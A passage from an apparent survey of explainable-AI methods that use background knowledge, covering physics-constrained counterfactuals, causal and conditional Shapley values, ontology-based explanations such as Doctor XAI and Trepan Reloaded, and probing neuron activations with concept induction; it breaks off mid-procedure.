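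The tree already contains the law about when water is liquid, so an accurate explanation of the tree reflects it automatically. Suppose, however, that another model receives the water's temperature as a third feature, separate from the other two. With the room at −10 °C and the heater adding 20 degrees, the water is at 10 °C. A search for the nearest "frozen" example could lower the water to −1 °C and leave the room and the heater unchanged, which is physically impossible in this simplified world. The missing law is a linear constraint:

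$$\text{water}'=\text{room}'+\text{heating}'$$

If the room stays at −10 °C, the search now has to reduce the heating to 10 degrees or less.

This constraint relates the model's inputs to each other but doesn't change its decisions. If the model has wrongly learned that water freezes at 2 °C, the explanation will give 12 degrees of heating as the limit, and an engineer can notice the mistake. A constraint that imposed the correct freezing point would hide this mistake.

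### Cases from engineering and science

Few published methods use physical laws in this way. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) stresses that a search for alternative engineering designs has to respect physical laws and manufacturing limits. But Patil, Ji and Aydin (2026), in *Physics-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series*, observe that existing methods rarely enforce physical plausibility. Ideally, a conservation law would constrain the explanation of a learned model, but the closest recent cases each differ from this.

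*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) makes the most thorough use of governing equations. It explains the decisions of software that chooses the cheapest way to run a power grid. The software is not a learned model, and its decisions must satisfy two kinds of equations. At every node of the network, the power flowing out along the lines equals generation minus demand. The flow along each line depends on the difference in voltage angle (a property of alternating current) between its two ends.

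In one example, a network has five generators, each with a capacity of 500 megawatts. The cheapest one supplies only 233.8 megawatts while more expensive ones run, because four power lines are at their limit. A user asks why the cheapest generator doesn't supply at least 400 megawatts. The program looks for the smallest change in demand that would make this part of the cheapest solution, and recalculates how the whole grid would run for each candidate change. It finds that demand at one node would have to be 190 megawatts instead of 140.

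The extra 50 megawatts of demand elsewhere change the flows and relieve one of the full lines, so the cheap generator can supply 166.2 megawatts more while the others together supply 116.2 less. A user who looked only at the costs of the limits could easily have blamed the wrong line, because a different line's limit appeared most costly in the original solution. As in the loan example, the program explains the decision by imposing a change and recomputing its effects. The explanation is also faithful to the decision because the software itself uses the equations.

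In *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization*, Mohammadian, Van Boven and Baker (2025) trained a neural network and a decision tree to predict whether a grid can meet a given pattern of demand, and then explained the models' predictions. When a model predicts that the grid cannot meet the demand, a search based on DiCE's objective finds changes in demand that would reverse the prediction. The search does not use the power-flow equations, but a conventional solver then uses them to check the result.

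Every infeasible test case became feasible in both the 30-node and the 300-node network. The result for the larger network is better than one might expect, because the neural network classified only 86.3 percent of test cases correctly there. Training had penalised it more heavily for wrongly declaring a case feasible, which probably helped. On average, the proposed changes were larger than those of an exact method that includes the equations from the start. Checking proposed changes afterwards can reject impossible ones, but does not guide the search to the smallest possible change.

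Patil and colleagues explain forecasts of solar particle events, bursts of protons and ions from the Sun that can damage satellites. Their random forest uses measurements of protons with energies above 10, 50 and 100 million electronvolts. The explainer penalises examples with more protons above a higher threshold than above a lower one. Such examples are impossible as the measurements are defined, because every proton above 50 million electronvolts is also above 10 million, but the paper presents the ordering as an empirical regularity of solar physics. The explainer also penalises values outside the historical range, so a storm larger than any on record counts as implausible.

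Their examples were much closer to the original measurements than those of standard DiCE, with an average distance of 4.42 compared with 27.93. This is probably because closeness was weighted more heavily, not because of the physical constraints. The examples were also much less varied. The paper does not report how often either method broke the ordering, so its results don't show whether the penalties worked.

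### Nonlinear laws and laws with limits

The power flowing along a line depends on the sine of the angle difference, but both grid studies use a linear approximation that replaces the sine with the angle itself. This overstates the flow by about 0.5 percent at 10 degrees and almost 5 percent at 30 degrees. If the grid operator's software uses the same approximation, the explanation describes the software's decision exactly. But it describes the grid only approximately, so a change in demand that barely satisfies the equations might still overload a real line.

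The approximation would be worse for water pipes, where the pressure lost to friction grows roughly with the square of the flow. Doubling the flow quadruples the loss, but a straight line fitted at the original flow would predict only a tripling.

In *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty by using recorded sensor readings instead of putting the equations into the search. Their system raises an alarm when the pressure at a sensor differs too much from the value predicted from the other sensors. The explanation shows how the readings would have had to differ for there to be no alarm. An unrestricted search might return negative pressures, so the program chooses the closest suitable set of readings from a period without leaks or faults. The water in the network obeys the conservation of mass and energy, so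 these readings are consistent with both laws, apart from measurement errors.

The differences between the actual and the chosen readings help to distinguish a leak from a faulty sensor, because a faulty sensor mostly affects its own reading, while a leak affects several. In simulations of a small network, a decision tree that used these differences recognised leaks with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.70 for a tree that used the prediction errors directly. However, the program can only offer situations that someone has recorded, so after an unusual change in demand, the nearest recorded situation may be far from the nearest possible one.

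A law may also hold only under certain conditions. In the rice example, Karimi and colleagues assume that the temperature falls by 1 °C for every 100 metres of altitude. That is about right for rising dry air, but the average in the lower atmosphere is closer to 0.65 °C, and on clear, still nights a valley can be colder than the slopes above it. For a field 300 metres higher, the two rates give a fall of 3 °C or about 2 °C. An explainer could try both rates and recommend the higher field only if the model predicts a better harvest with each.

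## Dividing credit among features that depend on each other

Knowledge of causes also matters for feature attributions, which divide a model's output among its features. The division is simple when features vary independently. But if two features always change together and the model uses only one, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit.

SHAP and many related methods use the Shapley value. It starts with no features and adds them one at a time, crediting each with the change in the output when it joins. That change can depend on which features are already present, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For feature $i$ out of $n$, this gives

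$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the coalition $S$ contains those already present. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ have known values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The credits add up to the difference between the output for this instance and the average output.

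$v(S)$ is hard to define because most models cannot run with features missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes its definition as "often the most consequential modelling choice". The usual solution fills in the absent features with values from other instances and averages the outputs. Independent Shapley values take the fill-in values from any instance, while conditional Shapley values take them only from instances that match the one being explained on the features in $S$. Many papers call independent values "marginal" or "interventional" and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

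### Sharing one unit of credit

Suppose a model predicts demand for rental bikes. Its inputs are temperature ($x_1$), which is 1 for warm and −1 for cold, and season ($x_2$), which is 1 for summer and −1 for winter. Summer days are always warm, winter days are always cold, and there are equally many of each. The model uses only temperature and returns $x_1$. On a summer day the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so there is one unit of credit to divide between the two features.

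$v$ is 0 when no features are present and 1 when temperature is present, with or without season. Only the value for season alone is in doubt.

- **Independent values.** The program keeps the season at summer and takes the temperature from any day. Half of those days are cold, so the average output is 0. Season adds nothing in either order, and the credits are (1, 0).
- **Conditional values.** The program takes the temperature only from summer days, which are all warm, so season alone gives 1. Whichever feature joins first gets all the credit, and the average over the two orders is (1/2, 1/2).
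- **Asymmetric values.** Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, also fill in absent features conditionally, but average only over orders that put known causes before their effects. Season influences temperature, so season joins first and the credits are (0, 1).

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders and changes how the program fills in absent features. The program uses the values they would have if someone set the present features by intervention, as in the causal models of the previous section. The table shows the credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$ under different assumptions about why the two always agree.

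| Relation between the features | Independent | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| a third factor causes both | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| each influences the other | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, so only background knowledge can determine which row applies.

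### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a feature the model ignores should get no credit. Cooper and Amgoud object to some sufficient reasons on the same grounds. Janzing and colleagues distinguish real-world features from the values entered into a program. A user can enter "summer" and "cold" together, even though nobody can make a summer day cold. In their view, an attribution should describe how the program responds to its inputs, so independent values are correct even when the real features depend on each other. They therefore disagree with the original theory behind SHAP, which called for conditional values and used independent ones as an approximation.

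Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's correct credit as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Independent values came closer to this standard than conditional values did, but this was to be expected, because for a linear model the standard is the formula for independent values.

The main objection to independent values is that they rely on impossible cases, such as Frye and colleagues' example of a husband who has never married. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) constructs an example in which the SHAP values depend on the model's outputs in regions without data, so two equally accurate models can have quite different attributions.

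The bike example shows why people disagree about whether this is a fault. A second model that used season instead of temperature would make the same prediction as the first every day. Independent values would be (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, while conditional values would be (1/2, 1/2) for both. A developer who wants to know what happens if the thermometer breaks needs to tell the two models apart, but a researcher studying what correlates with bike rentals does not, because which column a model uses is an accident of training.

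In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) also conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. To represent the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then set up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, starting with those given the most credit. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by independent values. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's independent value is exactly the effect of setting that feature to its average.

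For the second purpose, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than independent values did. But independent values did about as well when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the main calculation for the conditional values took six hours. For scientific questions, changing the model may be better than changing the attribution method.

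A refused applicant who wants to check what the bank's model used should get independent values. But these are a poor guide to action, because they leave out the effect of one feature on another. In the loan example from the previous section, they give salary a credit of 1 for each dollar above the average. Asymmetric values that put salary before savings include salary's effect on savings, and give it a credit of 2.5.

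Many users probably never make this choice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use independent values by default.

### Giving causes their share

Asymmetric values can reveal influences that pass through other features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on Adult Income and put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know this, but the method credits sex with every correlation between it and the later features, including any that result from how the survey selected people.

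In medicine, the order can change which measurements seem to matter. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer to predict how long they would live without a relapse. They measured performance with the C-index, roughly the probability that the model ranks two patients correctly, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The full model scored 0.754, and a model without any genetic data scored 0.731. This small difference may understate the importance of genes, because tumour stage carries some of the same information and the researchers assume that genes influence stage.

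| How the researchers divided the C-index | Genes | Tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional values | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Asymmetric values, genes before stage | 0.173 | 0.062 |

Genes account for about half of the model's advantage over guessing in the first row and about two thirds in the second, although both rows describe the same predictions. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn that even the asymmetric values do not measure causal effects without further assumptions.

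Asymmetric values are also sensitive to irrelevant information about order. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of 1/4. If a user then specifies that the first feature comes before the second, which it does not affect, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, while the causal values stay at 1/4 each.

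Heskes and colleagues also compared the methods on real bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Independent values gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, based on temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season. Causal values gave credit to both features and distinguished a cool day in October from a mild one in December.

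Another option is to assign credit to the links in a causal graph, so that a cause and its effect don't have to share it. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes an earlier method, Shapley Flow, that does this. In the simple bike example, the link from season to temperature and the link from temperature to the prediction would each get a credit of 1. A reader could then see that the model uses temperature and that temperature depends on season.

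### Supplying the missing knowledge

All the methods that account for dependence need more information than methods that assume features are independent. Conditional Shapley values require an estimate of how the absent features vary given the present ones, and there may be few matching instances to learn from. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to improve this estimate with models pretrained on many other tables.

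To compute causal values with the software package *shapr* (2025), the user must put groups of features in causal order and state whether a hidden common cause links the features within each group. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns a causal graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which uses patterns of statistical independence. These patterns are often not enough to determine the direction of a link. If the only features were season and temperature, for example, the algorithm could not determine which one influences the other.

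*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses rules from the database behind a dataset to divide credit among features. In its example, a 35-year-old applicant is refused a loan, and the data contain both age and life stage. A calculation that treats these features as independent may combine the age of 35 with the life stage "older", taken from a 63-year-old. RelShap applies the rule that age determines life stage, so it fills in "middle" instead. The credit for life stage then falls from 0.2299 to zero, and age becomes the most important feature.

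The model's output does respond to the life stage column, as the independent value of 0.2299 shows. RelShap gives the column a value of zero because, in the data, life stage adds no information once the age is known.

RelShap can also trace rows back to the original database records. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so in this mode fixing the age also fixes the job and the total of past transactions. This restriction is an accident of the sample, and a second 35-year-old would remove it. As with mined constraints on sufficient reasons, someone needs to check which dependencies hold outside the data.

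In tests where Lee and colleagues knew the dominant feature, RelShap identified it, but independent and conditional SHAP did not. All these estimates also vary randomly between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the calculations for fixed models on a diabetes dataset. Two runs agreed on the three most important features in 83.9 percent of comparisons for conditional values and 77.0 percent for independent ones.

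These differences may matter less to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in a study with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version improved the participants' performance, though explanations made them more confident.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Accounting for the dependence in the data can itself produce misleading credits. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise.

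A reading of 125 is normal for a healthy patient who has eaten 100 grams, but it suggests diabetes in a patient who has eaten nothing. So for a given reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and conditional values give breakfast size negative credit. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the other features as if someone had set them. A reading forced to 125 would give no information about the patient's health, so breakfast gets no credit. Their method requires a known causal graph, and it measures how features relate to the disease, not how a particular model uses them. An accurate model has to subtract the effect of breakfast from the reading, so a developer checking whether a model does this would want to see the negative credit.

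### Text messages and electricity in Senegal

*Explainability in Practice* (2022) describes a real case in which the attributions made sense only with knowledge from outside the data. State, Salat and colleagues used mobile-phone records to estimate what share of households had electricity around each of 1,587 phone towers in Senegal. The 18 features were six measures of network activity, each calculated for the number of calls, the length of calls and the number of text messages. The possible outputs were ten classes, each covering ten percentage points. The best model, a random forest, was right in 51.6 percent of cases and off by about one class on average.

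LIME and SHAP both gave the text-message features high importance, but neither method could show why text messages were related to electricity. State and colleagues knew that text-message data were sparse in eastern Senegal, where fewer households had electricity, and suggested that poverty and literacy might also contribute. They concluded that the model relied on features that really are related to electrification.

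The same knowledge also allows a less reassuring interpretation, that the records of text messages were incomplete in the east and the model learned to recognise the gap. In that case, it could fail once someone filled the gap. The attributions would look the same under either interpretation, so choosing between them requires knowing how the phone company collected its records.

The features also depend on each other, because one of the six measures, the ratio of outgoing to incoming activity, can be calculated from two of the others. The combined importance of the text-message features is therefore probably more reliable than their ranking.

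State and colleagues also found that the model classified 85.4 percent of urban towers correctly but only 30.1 percent of rural ones. They needed census figures on population density to find this gap, because density was not among the model's features. They describe the model as biased, but part of the gap may exist because rural areas were harder to classify, since they fell into all ten classes while urban areas fell into only the top four.

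In her 2024 thesis, *Explainability requirements and a declarative explanation tool*, State presents the Senegal study as a reason to integrate background knowledge into explanations, as ReasonX does. But the researchers' knowledge about text messages would be hard to write as a linear constraint. They needed it to interpret the attributions, whereas ReasonX uses knowledge to restrict which cases an explanation may use.

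## Using ontologies to choose comparison cases and terms

A lot of background knowledge is about which things are of the same kind. A doctor knows that a broken hand has more in common with a broken wrist than with food poisoning. An explainer that receives each diagnosis as a separate code lacks this knowledge but can get it from an ontology. Explainers use ontologies to find cases worth comparing with the one being explained, and to choose terms for describing the decision. Papi, Cima and colleagues argue in *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm* that explanations stated in a model's own features are hard for users to interpret.

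### Measuring closeness and generality

Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, describe an ontology as a collection of axioms, logical statements that pin down what the terms of a field mean. One of their examples is that every professor is a researcher with a tenured position. Axioms can also govern relations, so that if Mike supervises Bob, Bob cannot supervise Mike. At the core of an ontology is its hierarchy of concepts. A tiny medical one might look like this:

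- any condition
  - injuries
    - arm fractures
      - broken hand
      - broken wrist
    - burns
      - burned hand
  - infections
    - intestinal infections
      - food poisoning

A common measure of closeness is the Wu–Palmer similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{2\,d(L,R)}{d(a,L)+d(b,L)+2\,d(L,R)}$$

$R$ is the top of the hierarchy, $L$ is the lowest concept that includes both $a$ and $b$, and $d$ counts the steps between two concepts. For a broken hand and a broken wrist, $L$ is "arm fractures", two steps below the top, so their similarity is 4/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.67. For a broken hand and a burned hand, $L$ is one level higher, which gives 0.33. For a broken hand and food poisoning, $L$ is the top itself, so their similarity is zero.

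Generality depends on how much lies below a concept. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, measure it by information content, which is lower for more general concepts:

$$IC(c)=1-\frac{\log n(c)}{\log N}$$

Here $n(c)$ is the number of concepts at or below $c$, and $N$ is the number in the whole ontology. Both counts include an "empty" concept, which logicians place below all others. With $N=11$ in the example, the information content is 0.19 for injuries, 0.42 for arm fractures and 0.71 for a broken hand.

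Both measures depend on how finely the hierarchy divides the field. Adding a level, "fractures", between injuries and arm fractures would raise the similarity of a broken hand and a broken wrist from 0.67 to 0.75.

### From a patient's history to a rule

Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), in *Doctor XAI*, use an ontology to explain predictions about hospital patients. The black box, Doctor AI, is a neural network that takes the diagnoses from a patient's past visits and predicts those of the next visit. The diagnoses are coded in ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10. The part of a code before the decimal point gives the general condition, and the digits after it add detail.

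1. **Take the history.** It is a list of visits, each of which is a list of codes.
2. **Find similar patients.** Replacing one code with another costs 1 minus their similarity, while adding or deleting a code costs 1. The distance between two visits is the cheapest series of changes that turns one into the other. To compare whole histories, the program aligns the visits flexibly, so two patients can match even if one had more visits. It then selects the nearest patients, for example the nearest ten.
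3. **Generate variants.** The program picks a random code from a similar patient's history and deletes every code in that history with the same prefix.
4. **Label the variants.** Doctor AI predicts the next diagnoses for each one.
5. **Flatten the histories.** A decision tree needs one column per code, so the program turns each code's appearances into a single number. An appearance in the last visit counts as 1/2, one in the visit before that as 1/4, then 1/8, and so on.
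6. **Train a tree.** The explanation is the tree's decision rule for this patient.

One history in the paper contains seven different codes. Three begin with 276 (disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance), three begin with 530 (diseases of the oesophagus), and one is 507 (lung inflammation from inhaled material). If the program picks 276.4, it deletes all three 276 codes from every visit. Deleting codes individually would allow 128 combinations, but deleting them by group allows only eight.

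The program varies the histories of similar patients because small changes to a single history might all lead to the same prediction. The tree would then have no differing predictions to separate. State and colleagues had this problem with German credit records.

One condition in the paper's example of a finished rule requires the number for code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, to exceed 0.12. An appearance of the code in the third-to-last visit counts as 0.125, so the condition holds if the patient had this diagnosis in at least one of the last three visits.

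### How much the ontology helped

Panigutti and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained Doctor AI on records from the 7,499 patients with at least two visits and explained its predictions for 1,000 of them. Each prediction consisted of the ten most likely of 272 diagnosis groups.

For comparison, they replaced the deletions with random variation, which draws a new number for each code independently. In one version they also stopped using the ontology to choose neighbours and instead compared patients by the share of codes they had in common. The table gives the trees' average fidelity, measured by the F1 score.

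| Neighbours chosen by | Variants made by | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ontology | deleting related codes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ontology | random variation | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| shared codes | random variation | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The full method came first in every column, though by only 0.01 with 50 neighbours. Using the ontology only to choose neighbours did not reliably help. It did better than shared codes with 30 neighbours but slightly worse with 10 or 50. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the deletions.

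The ontology may account for little of even that gain, because deleting codes leaves the rest of a real patient's history intact, whereas random variation treats all codes as independent and can produce implausible patients. Deleting codes at random, regardless of their prefixes, would have been a fairer baseline.

The test also favours the full method because each tree was tested on variants made by the same method as its training data. When related codes disappear together, a tree can use the wrong one and still predict correctly. If Doctor AI's prediction depended on low sodium (276.1) but the tree used acidosis (276.2), few of the variants would reveal the mistake.

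Panigutti and colleagues also report that the trees matched Doctor AI almost perfectly on the actual patients, with scores of at least 0.98 out of 1. But this score also counts agreement on diagnoses that neither model predicts. If it covers all 272 groups, a tree that predicted ten groups, all wrong, would still score 0.93.

Doctor AI was not very accurate on these data. With ten predictions, it identified 35.0 percent of the diagnosis groups that patients received, compared with 38.3 percent for a simple baseline that repeats earlier diagnoses. With 30 predictions, it identified 63.1 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for the baseline. An explanation can still be faithful to a model with low accuracy, but a doctor is less likely to need one.

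A program can also show similar patients to the doctor instead of using them to train a tree. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* describes a system that finds the ten participants most similar to the patient and displays how their cognitive test scores changed over up to six years. It finds them using measurements from brain scans and model relevances, and uses an ontology of brain anatomy to help write the accompanying text.

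### Trees that favour general concepts

Confalonieri and colleagues use an ontology to choose the terms of an explanation. Their method, Trepan Reloaded, extends an older algorithm called Trepan, which trains a single decision tree to imitate an entire model. Trepan normally selects splits by information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about the model's decision:

$$IG(X)=H(S)-\sum_j\frac{|S_j|}{|S|}H(S_j)$$

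$S$ is the set of cases that reach this point in the tree, and $S_j$ contains those that go down branch $j$ when split on feature $X$. $H$ is the entropy. With two possible decisions, it is 0 when all cases get the same decision and 1 when they are evenly divided.

A developer first links each feature to a concept in the ontology. Trepan Reloaded then reduces the gain for specific concepts:

$$IG'(X)=\bigl(1-IC(X)\bigr)\,IG(X)$$

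A feature without a concept gets a score of zero, so the tree cannot use it.

In the paper's small loan ontology, gender has an information content of 0.46 because it has two concepts below it, male and female. The most specific concepts, those with nothing below them, have an information content of 0.73. Suppose being married is one of these, and a model grants 100 of 200 loan applications.

| Feature | Loans granted | Information gain | Adjusted gain |
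|---|---|---|---|
| married | 80 of 100 married, 20 of 100 unmarried | 0.278 | 0.075 |
| gender | 75 of 100 men, 25 of 100 women | 0.189 | 0.102 |

Trepan Reloaded splits on gender where Trepan would split on marriage. Similarly, gender became the first split in the researchers' own loan example because the ontology treated it as more general than being married or self-employed.

Later splits can make up for a weaker first one, so the new tree may predict the model's decisions almost as well. But many readers will assume the first split is the model's main criterion. In the table's example, they would conclude that gender matters most, although marriage predicts the model's decisions better. A bank could be accused of discrimination because of how someone arranged the ontology. Listing single, married, divorced and widowed under "marital status" would make that concept more general than gender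 and could reverse the order again.

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks for loan applications and heart disease, with an ontology of just under 30 concepts for each. The complexity score in the table combines the number of leaves and branches in a tree.

| Data | Fidelity, Trepan | Fidelity, Trepan Reloaded | Complexity, Trepan | Complexity, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
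| Heart disease | 89.2% | 88.2% | 3.56 | 3.46 |
| Loans | 92.7% | 92.6% | 2.89 | 2.63 |

The trees became slightly simpler and lost little fidelity, and participants in a user study found them easier to work with. However, the loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the new trees could not include either. The small loss of fidelity suggests that the other features usually lead to the same predictions. But if the network refused someone because of a bad credit record, the tree would have to show a different reason.

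### Missing concepts, billing codes and broad terms

Trepan Reloaded handles missing concepts in a risky way, because a reader of the tree cannot tell that a feature was never eligible. Giving such features an average information content would be safer, because the tree could still use them without favouring them. Missing concepts are likely whenever developers move an explainer to a new organisation. *Using ontologies to facilitate healthcare process mining and analysis* notes that healthcare systems use many coding systems, which differ between and even within countries.

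A complete hierarchy can also group things in ways that don't suit the comparison. Panigutti and colleagues mention that hospitals assign ICD-9 codes at the end of a stay and use them for billing. The classification places diabetes with kidney complications among metabolic diseases, but chronic kidney disease among diseases of the urinary system. A kidney specialist would consider the two closely related, but they meet only at the top of the hierarchy, so their Wu–Palmer similarity is zero, the same as for a broken hand and food poisoning.

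*xMICD* (2026) discusses the ICD-10 code Z66, which records a Do Not Resuscitate order rather than a disease. Such an order usually indicates a terminal illness or the failure of several organs. When the researchers explained a model that used individual codes, Z66 was not among the most influential ones, probably because hospitals record it rarely or inconsistently. Their own method represents codes as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and uses the similarity between these to reveal connections such as the one between Z66 and severe illness. Embeddings can capture relations that a hierarchy misses, but their dimensions often have no clinical meaning, so an explanation that cites "dimension 37" would not help a doctor.

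The researchers also found that explanations using individual codes were fragmented, and that grouping the codes into categories such as respiratory disorders gave a clearer overview. But a broad category can hide a distinction the model makes. The prefix 276 covers both too much potassium and too little, which require opposite treatments. If a model predicts a much higher risk for one than for the other, "electrolyte disorder" is a poor explanation.

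A program could check for this by replacing the patient's code with others from the same category. If the prediction changes substantially, the category is too broad for this explanation. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) instead adapts the level of detail to the reader. Developers debugging a model may want to see every feature separately, while doctors get features in groups that make clinical sense. The potassium example suggests that doctors sometimes need the detail too.

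### Ontologies that describe explanations

An ontology can also describe explanations themselves. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) provides one for people who design software. Its concepts include users, their questions, a system's recommendations and the knowledge behind them. It defines nine types of explanation and lists what each requires.

For example, a designer can ask, "What are the components of a scientific explanation?" According to the ontology, such an explanation can draw on either a recommendation together with scientific knowledge from a study or a scientific method, or a recommendation that already uses such knowledge. Someone building a program that recommends drugs would learn that the program needs access to the relevant studies. The answer contains nothing about any particular drug, and the ontology does not write the explanation.

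*An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes a later version that covers fifteen types of explanation. In a credit-approval example, data scientists receive rules that describe the decisions, loan officers see typical customers, and applicants learn which factors would change the outcome. Once a designer has recorded what each explanation draws on, a program can work out its type by logical inference. For instance, it classifies an explanation as contrastive if the record includes facts for one outcome and facts against another.

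This classification concerns only an explanation's structure, so an explanation that cites the wrong facts about an applicant would still count as contrastive. Chari evaluated the ontology largely by showing that it can answer a set of questions designers might ask, which demonstrates its coverage but not the quality of the resulting explanations.

### Knowledge graphs

Chari stores the explanations for each example in a knowledge graph, where a link can represent a fact, such as that a drug treats a disease. Models can learn to predict links missing from such a graph. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) explains each prediction by finding a small set of existing links that support it.

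The paper distinguishes between explaining a phenomenon and explaining a model. Its method aims mainly to explain the phenomenon, so it looks for patterns that support the true answer. For example, a drug might treat a disease by blocking a protein involved in the disease, and the graph may link the drug to the protein and the protein to the disease. But the model could have predicted the treatment for some other reason, such as the drug's similarity to a well-known one.

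The researchers also study the model by measuring how its performance depends on the selected links. They use the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model ranks the true answer first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. They run the model on the full graph, on the selected links alone, and on the full graph without those links. If the true answer ranked first in the first two runs but tenth in the last, the reciprocal ranks would be 1, 1 and 0.1. The selected links would then be sufficient for the prediction, and the model would depend heavily on them. If removing the links made no difference, the rest of the graph would be enough for the model's answer, even if the links were true. The researchers apply these measures to NBFNet, a neural network that combines paths through a graph, using WN18RR, a dataset of relations between word meanings.

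The measure tracks the rank of the true answer, even when the model ranks a false one higher. In that case, it shows which links raise the true answer's rank. Finding the cause of the error would require repeating the runs and tracking the model's own answer instead.

Explainers for images can use an ontology to put into words a heatmap, which marks the areas that influenced a prediction. In *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, a program matches heatmaps of chest X-rays to anatomical regions and then to findings in a radiological ontology. The ontology classifies pleural effusion, for example, as a type of fluid collection. Every explanation therefore uses proper medical terms, whatever the model used to make its prediction. If the model relied on a hospital's marker that overlapped the lung on the X-ray, the program could translate the heatmap into a lung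 finding and make this reliance harder to notice.

*OCCAM* (2026) edits the concepts in an image, records how much each edit affects the prediction, and stores the results in a knowledge graph of images, classes, concepts and evidence. Users find relations between concepts and classes by combining the results for many images, rather than taking them from a ready-made hierarchy. The graph can therefore contain links that a zoological ontology would not. For example, if a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, the graph can connect the watermark to the class "horse", provided that the program has identified the watermark as a concept and tested it.

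## Testing a network's internals against known concepts and laws

Most of the explanations so far concern how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. A neural network also computes many values in between, and researchers can try to find out what these represent. Each neuron produces a number called its activation, which is high for some inputs and low for others. Background knowledge supplies candidate descriptions of what the inputs with high activations have in common, such as "contains a crosswalk". Researchers can also test a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, called a direction.

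### From photographs to a label

Concept induction is a form of logical reasoning that takes positive examples, negative examples and an ontology, and looks for a description that fits only the positive ones. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, kitchen and street. They examined a layer of 64 neurons near the output. For neuron 1, the procedure went as follows:

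1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network. The neuron's highest activation was 10.90.
2. Photographs with at least 80 percent of this maximum (8.72) became positive examples, and those with at most 20 percent (2.18) became negative ones.
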